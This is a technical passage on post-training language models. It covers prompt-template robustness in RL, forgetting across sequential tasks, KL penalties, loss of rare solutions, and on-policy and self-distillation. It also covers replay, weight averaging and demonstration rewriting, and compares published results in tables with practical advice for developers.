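In Chu and colleagues' card game, RL improved performance under a new rule even though the training prompts always stated the old one. But models trained with RL can still overfit to a prompt. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained vision-language models with GRPO on either one prompt template or five. They then tested the models on up to 15 templates that worded the same request differently. Each cell gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the training template, then on the varied templates.

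| Test | Before RL | RL, one template | RL, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 68.4 / 69.6 | 70.1 / 65.7 | 70.0 / 69.3 | 68.6 / 68.9 |
| Radiology (VQA-RAD) | 64.7 / 66.3 | 73.5 / 71.2 | 71.0 / 69.7 | 72.6 / 73.4 |
| Pathology (PathVQA) | 43.0 / 42.4 | 48.1 / 41.4 | 45.8 / 43.2 | 49.3 / 48.5 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 66.8 / 67.2 | 69.1 / 66.7 | 68.9 / 68.0 | 69.5 / 69.7 |

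With one template, the model gained 5 points in pathology but lost all of that gain when the wording changed. Using five templates reduced the average drop over all seven tests from 2.9 points to 1.1, but also somewhat lowered accuracy on the training template in the two medical tests. A smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model, since in radiology the model trained on one template did better under varied wording than the one trained on five. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the average drop was only 1.3 points with one template and 0.9 with five.

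Tang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to frozen prompts, as in SFT, because a model loses no reward by ignoring a format instruction that never changes. The usual reward is also zero for both a wrong answer and a correct answer in the wrong format, so it doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

PIRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if the checking program can't find an answer. It also trains the model on slightly altered internal representations of the instruction and penalizes it when its predictions change. In an ablation, training with five templates and this reward worked about as well without the alterations as with them. A developer could therefore start with the templates and the reward, which are much easier to add.

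### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had overstated retention under RL because they used old datasets that the models may already have seen in pretraining. For *RL Forgets!*, they built a benchmark from five datasets released in 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on the five tasks in turn. The first column of results shows the average of the scores on each task just after training on it, the second shows the average on the same tasks after all five rounds of training, and the third covers other image tests.

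| Method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Other image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GRPO lost about 11 points by the end of the sequence, and GSPO, a newer RL algorithm, lost 14. SFT lost 22, so RL caused less forgetting, but still too much for a developer to ignore.

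Since the usual KL penalty doesn't measure changes in the model's answers to old prompts, Luo and colleagues looked for a way to limit those changes without storing old data. For small weight changes, the KL divergence on old prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac12\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where θ̃ₖ is a weight's value after the old task, θₖ is its current value, and Fₖ measures how sensitive the old behavior is to that weight. Calculating Fₖ requires old prompts, so they estimate which weights matter from how far each one moved while the model was learning the old task.

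The proposed remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), marks the weights that changed most in each matrix during a task. While the model learns later tasks, CPO penalizes the absolute size of any further change to these weights. The choice of weights mattered, since the final average was 67.3, compared with 56.2 when CPO protected randomly chosen weights.

The theory explains only part of this success. The approximation above suggests a penalty on squared changes, but that version reached only 57.4. Luo and colleagues suggest that squaring penalizes small changes too little, so many of them can add up. CPO has also had few tests beyond this benchmark, where it worked on models of three sizes from one family.

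### What a larger KL penalty does

The KL penalty has other uses besides preventing forgetting. With it, RL maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β is the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^{r/β} and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a model that started with success rate p ends with

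$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

The table applies this formula to an easy and a hard problem.

| β | Success rate, starting from 10% | KL from the starting model, in the 10% case | Success rate, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 | 13% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 | 96% |

Raising β keeps the model closer to where it started, but it also leaves the model giving more wrong answers, especially on problems it rarely solved before. A β of 0.2 hardly limits improvement on the easier problem but prevents most of the possible improvement on the harder one. These values illustrate the pattern and aren't recommended settings, because GRPO rescales rewards and real training stops before reaching the best policy.

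The penalty can also preserve variety. Every correct answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so correct answers keep their original proportions to one another. Without the penalty, the objective does not preserve these proportions. In the simplified model that Cheng, Huang and colleagues analyse, training then eventually leaves only the valid strategies that were most common at the start. In theory, even a very small β prevents this with almost no loss of reward, but a real run may end long before such a weak penalty has any effect.

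The penalty didn't reliably help retention in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The case for it is stronger with a learned reward, such as InstructGPT's, because it stops the model from moving far from its starting point to exploit errors in the reward. An automatic check of a final answer is usually harder to exploit, and many recent RL recipes for reasoning leave the penalty out.

### Losing rare solutions

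RL can raise pass@1, the average success rate, while lowering the number of problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarizes the debate over what this means. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts, and concluded that RL makes existing solutions more likely without adding new abilities. But ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, reported that the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts.

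In later experiments, RL narrowed the range of problems a model could solve on some tasks and widened it on others. After Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics, pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a 7B base model overtook its RL-trained version on AIME at 64 attempts, while a 32B base model never did. On logic-grid puzzles, RL extended what both sizes could solve. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, recovered some of the lost variety, so part of the decline comes from how developers sample the model.

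Whether RL keeps a rare solution depends largely on whether the solution appears during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where the model can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one. If a right one does appear, RL can make it common, which may be what happened on BoxNet.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the losses on continued training after most of the gains have been made. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs with eight rollouts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The drop in pass@256 did not show up in the training reward, because the model's success rate on its training problems kept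 rising throughout.

Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's true success rate on a single attempt. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and p is 1/8, pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers to other problems less varied. The argument is a little too strong, because one success in eight doesn't show that p is 1/8. If p is 1%, the model still succeeds at least once in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, which more training could raise.

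When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. There were no correct answers to reinforce, but the reward scheme also lowered the probability of wrong answers, which left more probability for other answers. GRPO can't do this by itself, because its advantages are all zero when every rollout fails.

They also found that after ordinary RL, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes would happen by chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and might then solve it in the next 256 without any training.

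Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for new strategies more directly by comparing 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the RL-trained model on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. About 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16, but this doesn't show that RL created those approaches, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

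The evidence supports the claim that RL often makes a model's answers less varied in subjects the base model already knows well, but it does not show that RL can never extend what a model can solve. For someone who asks for a single answer, higher pass@1 usually outweighs the loss of variety. Variety matters more when a program can check many attempts, or when the developer plans further RL that will need varied answers.

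### Strategies that fail on harder problems

A model can also learn a good strategy and then abandon it when problems become harder. Pang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, using functions that turn one string of digits into another. The model sees a function's code and an output, and has to find inputs that produce that output.

As an invented example, suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. For the output 304, the first input digit must be 3 or 8, the second 0 or 5, and the third 4 or 9. Working backwards like this, which Pang and Wang call derivation, quickly gives all eight solutions. Enumeration means guessing up to 1,000 whole strings and checking each one.

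Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with RL on outputs of four to six digits, and was asked for two solutions each time. It solved about 90% of problems with new functions of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation in less than 50% of its answers and often listed guesses until it reached the length limit. Its accuracy was only 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

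When problems with exactly one solution made up half the training data, the model used derivation nearly twice as often on the harder sets and was much more accurate, though its accuracy on problems like the original training ones stayed about the same. The added problems were less like the harder tests, which ask for several solutions, than the original ones were, and they weren't clearly more difficult. Pang and Wang suggest that with a single solution, guessing succeeds less often relative to derivation, so RL favours derivation more strongly. Two other changes that made guessing less useful, a shorter length limit and extra restrictions on the solutions, also increased derivation.

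Using derivation more often didn't always make the model more accurate. The model used it most when single-solution problems made up three quarters of the data, but it also made more arithmetic mistakes and had less practice in giving several answers. The equal mixture did best, averaging 39.8% on six mathematics tests, compared with 35.9% without the added problems, though several of these tests are so small that a few questions could account for much of the difference.

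### Checks and remedies during RL

Before RL starts, the developer should run every test on the base model, drawing many samples per problem to measure pass@k. During training, format, answer length and validation accuracy are quick enough to check every 20 to 50 steps. The developer can run the other tests on only a few saved checkpoints, but the programming collapse after about 100 steps shows that testing only at the end is too late.

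| Check | Sign of a problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems from the trained task | It levels off while training reward rises | Stop, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Easy and hard tests in other subjects | Easy tests fall first | Add easier problems or examples from those subjects |
| Answer length | Answers shrink and multi-step problems suffer | Restart after SFT on long reasoning |
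| The same questions in unfamiliar wording | Accuracy drops or answers can't be read | Vary the templates and score format separately from correctness |
| Tasks from earlier training stages | Scores fall after a later task | Protect the weights that moved most on those tasks |
| Pass@k at large k | It falls while pass@1 barely changes | Stop earlier, or spend more rollouts on unsolved problems |
| Harder versions of the task, with a sample of answers read in full | The model switches to guessing | Add problems on which guessing rarely works |

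When a model never solves the hardest problems, even with more rollouts, ordinary RL has no successful answers to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for this case. Training on easier versions first may help by producing some successes for RL to reinforce.

When a score falls sharply, it is worth repeating the test with the chat template used in RL before changing the training. If the score recovers, the model still has the ability, and the developer can either keep using that template or train the model on several templates.

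## Learning new material while protecting earlier abilities

A company that wants a model to answer questions about its internal documents usually starts with a model that already follows instructions. RL is a poor way to teach the model their contents, because it is unlikely to sample facts it has never seen. SFT can teach these facts, but it may damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) studies this case with Qwen3-8B and the company's own documents.

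| Qwen3-8B | Company questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

The chat data paired prompts from the Tülu 3 collection with new answers sampled from Qwen3-8B itself. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B protected chat ability less well. Mixing in chat data prevented most of the damage, but the model also learned less about the company. Neither the mixtures nor chat data alone kept the original instruction-following score. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still lost instruction-following ability.

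The final step used only chat prompts, yet the score on company questions rose by 5 points. The model had probably learned some of the facts already but couldn't use them well in its answers. Thinking Machines doesn't report distilling the documents-only model, so we can't tell whether the first stage needs chat data when distillation follows. The evidence is also limited to one model and one private set of questions.

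### Why a model's own answers can harm it

Fine-tuning on chat data alone can harm even the model that generated the data. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers, its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate they tried.

The likely cause is sampling noise. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Nine times in ten, the stored answer contains the common token, and SFT raises that token's score by 0.1 times the learning rate. One time in ten, it contains the rare token, and SFT lowers the common token's score by 0.9 times the learning rate. These updates cancel on average but rarely within a single batch, so the model changes. The stored answers are then no longer samples from the current model, so the training has become off-policy.

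Smaller steps reduce this noise. In the company experiment, instruction following partly recovered as the learning rate fell towards zero. The same drift may explain why Self-SFT caused so much forgetting in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

Training on the original model's full next-token probabilities avoids the problem at the start, because the update is zero when the model being trained matches the original exactly, whichever token the stored answer contains.

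### On-policy distillation from an earlier model

On-policy distillation avoids stored answers altogether. The student, which is the model in training, writes new answers, and a fixed teacher scores every token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\big(\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

which is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, KL(π‖π_teacher). Each round of training has four steps:

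1. Sample answers from the student, as in RL.
2. Run the teacher over each answer to find the probability it would have given each token.
3. Give each token an advantage equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. Update the student with an RL loss, then sample again.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.47. In practice, Thinking Machines judges each token only by its own difference in log probability and ignores its effect on later tokens.

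GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same advantage, but a teacher can locate the mistake. In one example, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the phrases that begin the wrong approach but not the final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it.

More detailed feedback can save a lot of compute. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's results for a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability and a student that sometimes writes what the teacher would write, so Qwen3-8B first had to learn the documents through SFT. The original model, which still had the old behavior, then served as the teacher to restore it.

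### A model that teaches itself from demonstrations

A company that has just built a new tool has no earlier model that knows how to use it, though it may have example requests with correct calls. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, make a teacher out of the model itself. The teacher sees the request and an expert demonstration, with an instruction to write its own response. The student sees only the request. For a demonstration c, the loss in their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is

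$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c)\big).$$

The student writes one answer to each request. The student and teacher both compute next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After each update, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's. A frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. The theory uses the KL direction shown above, but the opposite direction worked better in practice.

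The demonstration-conditioned teacher has to be accurate without being too far from the base model. On ToolUse, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of requests without a demonstration and 100% with one. The demonstration contains the correct call, so the perfect score is less informative than the distances. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT.

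Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT on chemistry, tool use and medical questions. It learned more than SFT on all three tasks and forgot less, and a single model learned the three in sequence without losing the earlier ones. However, the researchers chose each method's settings only by accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that SFT came close to self-distillation on two of three tasks when it was tuned to retain earlier abilities.

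The new facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The last column covers indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
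| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Base model given the right article | 91% | 100% |

The last row shows the best case for retrieval, in which a search system always finds the relevant document and adds it to the prompt. A real system would sometimes pick the wrong document, but a company that can search its documents reliably may not need to train the facts into the model.

SDFT also helped when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on the medical task. SFT on short answers lowered this to 23.5% and shortened the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens.

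SDFT depends on how well the model can use a demonstration in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but 4 points better with a 7B model and 7 points better with a 14B model. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student can also copy phrases such as "Based on the text", although its prompt includes no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

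### When self-distillation forgets

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results with a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the teacher receives extra information about the problem, such as a correct solution, and the student again learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four tasks in turn and measured its average score on ten tests after each task.

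| Method | Before training | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, fixed teacher | 61.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
| SDPO, teacher moving 5% towards the student each step | 61.6 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

SDPO with a fixed teacher learned mathematics faster than GRPO, raising the AIME score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, it had lost most of that gain, and its ToolUse score had fallen from 48.9% before training to 9.9%.

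With the moving teacher, the model endlessly repeated the command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had required boxed answers, while the tool-use prompts required a different format. Wang and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which the student overuses a common token, the teacher absorbs the student's weights and assigns that token a higher probability, and the student then uses it even more. Changing the task order avoided complete collapse, but the losses were still severe. In mathematics training, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the AIME score from 34.4% to 55.0%.

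These runs don't isolate the effect of self-distillation, because SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per update. In a similar sequence with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary SFT also fell to zero on every test by the third task, so collapse isn't unique to self-distillation. A lower learning rate might have prevented much of the damage.

Wang and colleagues also explain why on-policy answers are not enough to keep a model close to its starting point. Among all policies with the same success rate, let Q be the one nearest the base model. For any other policy P with that success rate,

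$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{base})=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{base})+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

In the earlier example with two correct answers, the nearest always-correct policy was 0.92 nats from the base model. Suppose the teacher's extra information points to the rarer answer and the student learns to give only that one. The student is then 2.30 nats from the base model, which is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, further than necessary. This happens even though the student practised on its own answers, because it learned the teacher's preference between them. The example shows that self-distillation can move a model further than necessary, but not that it moves a model further than GRPO, which doesn't reach the nearest policy exactly either.

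*iSDFT* (2026) tries to reduce this movement by limiting the pull towards the teacher. It places ordinary SDFT at the extreme end of a scale because SDFT treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution.

### Replaying old material

Replay mixes earlier material into the new training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, but most developers who start from a published model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that text from the model itself can take its place. They minimize

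$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}},$$

where λ sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can be ordinary next-token loss on old text, or the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities to the current model's.

In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition in turn. Without replay, it forgot each task as it learned the next. When it generated examples of the old tasks before each new stage and trained on them too, it forgot nothing.

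For a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They produced replay text by having the model generate from only the marker that begins a document. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the model's original predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three multiple-choice tests. The same penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data, but ordinary next-token training on those data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, because it taught the model to imitate unfamiliar text.

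Replay can't help much if the model has no room for new information. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model of the same size pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This suggests that longer pretraining can worsen forgetting by using up the model's capacity, in addition to the effect of sharpness that Rofin and colleagues studied. The capacity limit may matter less in larger models.

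The choice of replay text matters for an assistant. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) taught three models of about 4B parameters new facts from technical documents and recent biomedical articles. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions. The study then compared several kinds of replay material. The gain is the improvement, in percentage points, on questions about the new facts, and the general loss is the average drop over five tests.

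| Replay material | Gain in facts | General loss | Change in following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| The new factual answers, with a KL penalty | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| Answers to general instructions from a public dataset | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| The model's own answers, next-token loss | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
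| The model's own answers, KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

A KL penalty on the factual answers barely protected instruction following, because it left the model's other responses almost unconstrained. Unprompted text protected it much better, but not as well as answers to real instructions. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, which could easily have missed this difference. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, even SFT without replay lowered the multiple-choice MMLU score by only 0.4 points on average.

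Much of the damage from SFT came from models learning to answer too briefly. The factual answers averaged about 30 tokens, and after SFT the median response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model wrote a single eight-word sentence that included a capital letter.

Training on the model's own stored answers worked well here even with next-token loss, although Thinking Machines found that such training can do harm. These findings don't conflict, because sampling noise lowers scores by a few points, while SFT on new facts without replay can lower them by dozens.

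Replay doubled the number of sequences in each update, but the model wrote its answers only once, and the developer could reuse them for another set of documents. SDFT did worse in this comparison, gaining 8.5 points and losing 14.2. However, Shi and colleagues tuned the replay settings but didn't search for the best learning rate for every method. Their replay prompts also covered mostly the same abilities as their tests, so protection may be weaker for abilities missing from the prompts.

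Developers with access to the original data can combine both kinds of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on new material, part of its base model's public post-training data, and new answers from the base model.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Averaging a trained model's weights with the base model's, which helped an over-trained model benefit from later RL, can also restore some earlier abilities. WiSE-FT, an earlier method for fine-tuned image classifiers, did this to keep more of the original model's robustness. If W₀ is a weight in the base model and W₁ is the same weight after training, the averaged model uses

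$$W=(1-s)\,W_0+s\,W_1,$$

where s is the share of the trained model. Wang and colleagues applied this to the model they had trained on mathematics with SDPO.

| Share of the trained model | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) | Logic puzzles | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.3 | 48.3 | 63.4 | 79.2 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 51.7 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
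| 0.7 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 72.1 | 63.7 |
| 1 (trained model) | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 64.3 |

Averaging is useful when the new ability appears early on the path from the old weights to the new ones and most of the damage comes later. Here, a share of 0.3 kept about two thirds of the gain on AIME, with only a third of the loss on logic puzzles. But performance doesn't always change steadily along the path, since a share of 0.7 did worse on logic puzzles than either the base or the trained model.

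Wang and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to keep only the 16 strongest components of each weight change, which they applied at half strength. The resulting model scored 50.2% on AIME and 79.4% on logic puzzles. Compared with plain averaging at a share of 0.5, this preserved more of the logic ability but scored 1.5 points lower on AIME. GRPO alone had a slightly higher average across the ten tests than any of the averaged models. Wang and colleagues didn't apply averaging to the models that had lost the most ability after several tasks, so it is unclear how much of that loss averaging could reverse.

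### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own style

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite each expert solution before training to be more like what the model would have written. Their target is the base model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, which is also the target of the oracle labels in the ParityMNIST experiment.

Simply sampling until the model finds a correct answer could take too long on a hard problem. The rewriting therefore begins with the model continuing a partial answer in its own words while it can see the expert solution. The algorithm repeatedly cuts the current draft at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It replaces the old draft y with the new draft y′ with probability

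$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\cdot\frac{\kappa(y\mid y')}{\kappa(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$

where p is the model's probability for a draft without the expert solution, and κ is the probability of producing one draft from the other with the solution in view. If the model is equally likely to propose either draft but half as likely to write the new one unaided, it accepts the new draft half the time. After many steps, the drafts should drift towards wording the model would naturally use.

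The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with accuracy on the new task followed by the average on five earlier abilities.

| Training | Chemistry | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 / 60.3 | 35.3 / 60.3 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 / 52.0 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
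| SFT after repeated rewriting | 66.0 / 58.6 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

Repeated rewriting helped in chemistry, but on medical questions a single rewrite was almost as good. The full procedure also takes a lot of compute. It generates about NT²/4B tokens for a solution of T tokens, where N is the number of rewriting attempts per stage and B is the number of tokens added at each stage. At the settings Karan and colleagues used, that is well over 100,000 tokens for a solution of the maximum length. The rewriting is done only once, but the rewritten solutions don't transfer between models. Qwen did very badly when trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo.

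Rewriting training data has had mixed results in reducing forgetting when models learn new facts. It didn't reduce forgetting in experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues. Shi and colleagues found that SFT lowered general ability by 11.5 points with rewritten answers and by 28.1 points without them, though rewriting also made the gain on the new facts 2.5 points smaller.

When a model almost always fails at a task, it may learn more from correcting its own failed answers. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models revise their wrong answers while seeing an expert solution, and kept only the revisions that passed an automatic check. The models gained 56.9 points on three tasks, including reading clocks, and lost 1.5 points on earlier abilities. With SFT they gained 52.9 and lost 16.6, and with self-distillation they gained 19.3 and lost 6.2.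 Self-distillation probably gained so little because comparing token probabilities along a thoroughly wrong answer doesn't show the student a complete correct one.

### Giving the tuned model's answer to its parent

If a tuned model already exists, its developer can leave its weights and those of its parent, the model before tuning, unchanged. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the tuned model answers a question first. The parent then receives the question and this answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains a concrete error, and writes the final response.

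| Test | Parent | Tuned model | Parent with the tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Following instructions, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics with format rules, correct answers | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| The same problems, format rules followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Estimating nutrition from non-English descriptions, reply in the right language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

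The combination kept most of what each model did well. Smaller parents sometimes copied only the final answer and ignored the format rules, which larger parents did less often. The method also works when the second model isn't the parent. An answer from a tuned Qwen3-4B reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error in nutrition estimates from 17.44 to 14.08, a lower error than either model had alone.

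Every question now needs two answers, so the user waits longer and the developer must run two models. A company assistant would also be a harder case than these tests, because the parent model was never trained on the company's documents and could easily repeat a false statement about them.

### What each method needs

No experiment has compared all of these methods, but their practical requirements differ enough to rule some of them out.

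| Method | Old data | Teacher | Extra sampling | Extra memory or storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of original data | Yes | Only with a KL penalty | None | The old data, and the original model with a KL penalty |
| Replay of the model's own answers | General prompts only | Only with a KL penalty | Once, before training | Stored answers, and the original model with a KL penalty |
| On-policy distillation | General prompts only | The earlier model | Throughout training | A second model during training |
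| Self-distillation | None | The model with a demonstration | Throughout training | Usually a second copy of the weights |
| Rewriting demonstrations | None | None during training | Once, but possibly a lot | The rewritten demonstrations |
| Averaging weights | None | None | None, apart from testing several shares | The base model's weights |
| Tuned answer as context | None | None | Two answers to every question | Both models while in use |

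For the company assistant, replaying the model's own answers to general instructions is a sensible first choice because it needs no old data and fits into ordinary SFT. The prompts should cover the abilities users need, and the tests should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. If instruction following still drops, on-policy distillation from the original model can use the same prompts to recover it.

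For a new tool with good demonstrations, it makes sense to try SFT at a low learning rate first, then to try rewriting the demonstrations once. Self-distillation is worth the extra compute if both methods still cause too much forgetting and the model can use a demonstration well. During training, the developer should watch for repeated phrases and test the model on earlier tools after it learns each new one. If only a finished model is available, weight averaging is the quickest repair to try.

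## Combining several specialties in one model

Most developers want one model that can solve mathematics problems, write code, use tools and hold a conversation, but training for one of these can make the model worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on the Countdown number game. The model's score on the game rose from 1% to 77%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67% to 30%. Adding ordinary mathematics problems to the training data kept the programming average at 64%, but the model reached only 54% on Countdown.

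A developer can train one model with RL on all the domains, either together or one after another. Alternatively, the developer can train a separate specialist for each domain from the same starting model, then merge their weights or distill the specialists into one student model.

### RL on all domains, together or in turn

Mixed RL puts prompts from every domain into the same run and scores each answer with its own domain's check. It needs no specialist models, and the model keeps training on every domain, which limits forgetting. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as an example. The engineering is harder, because one system has to run every kind of check, and changing the recipe for one domain can mean restarting the whole run.

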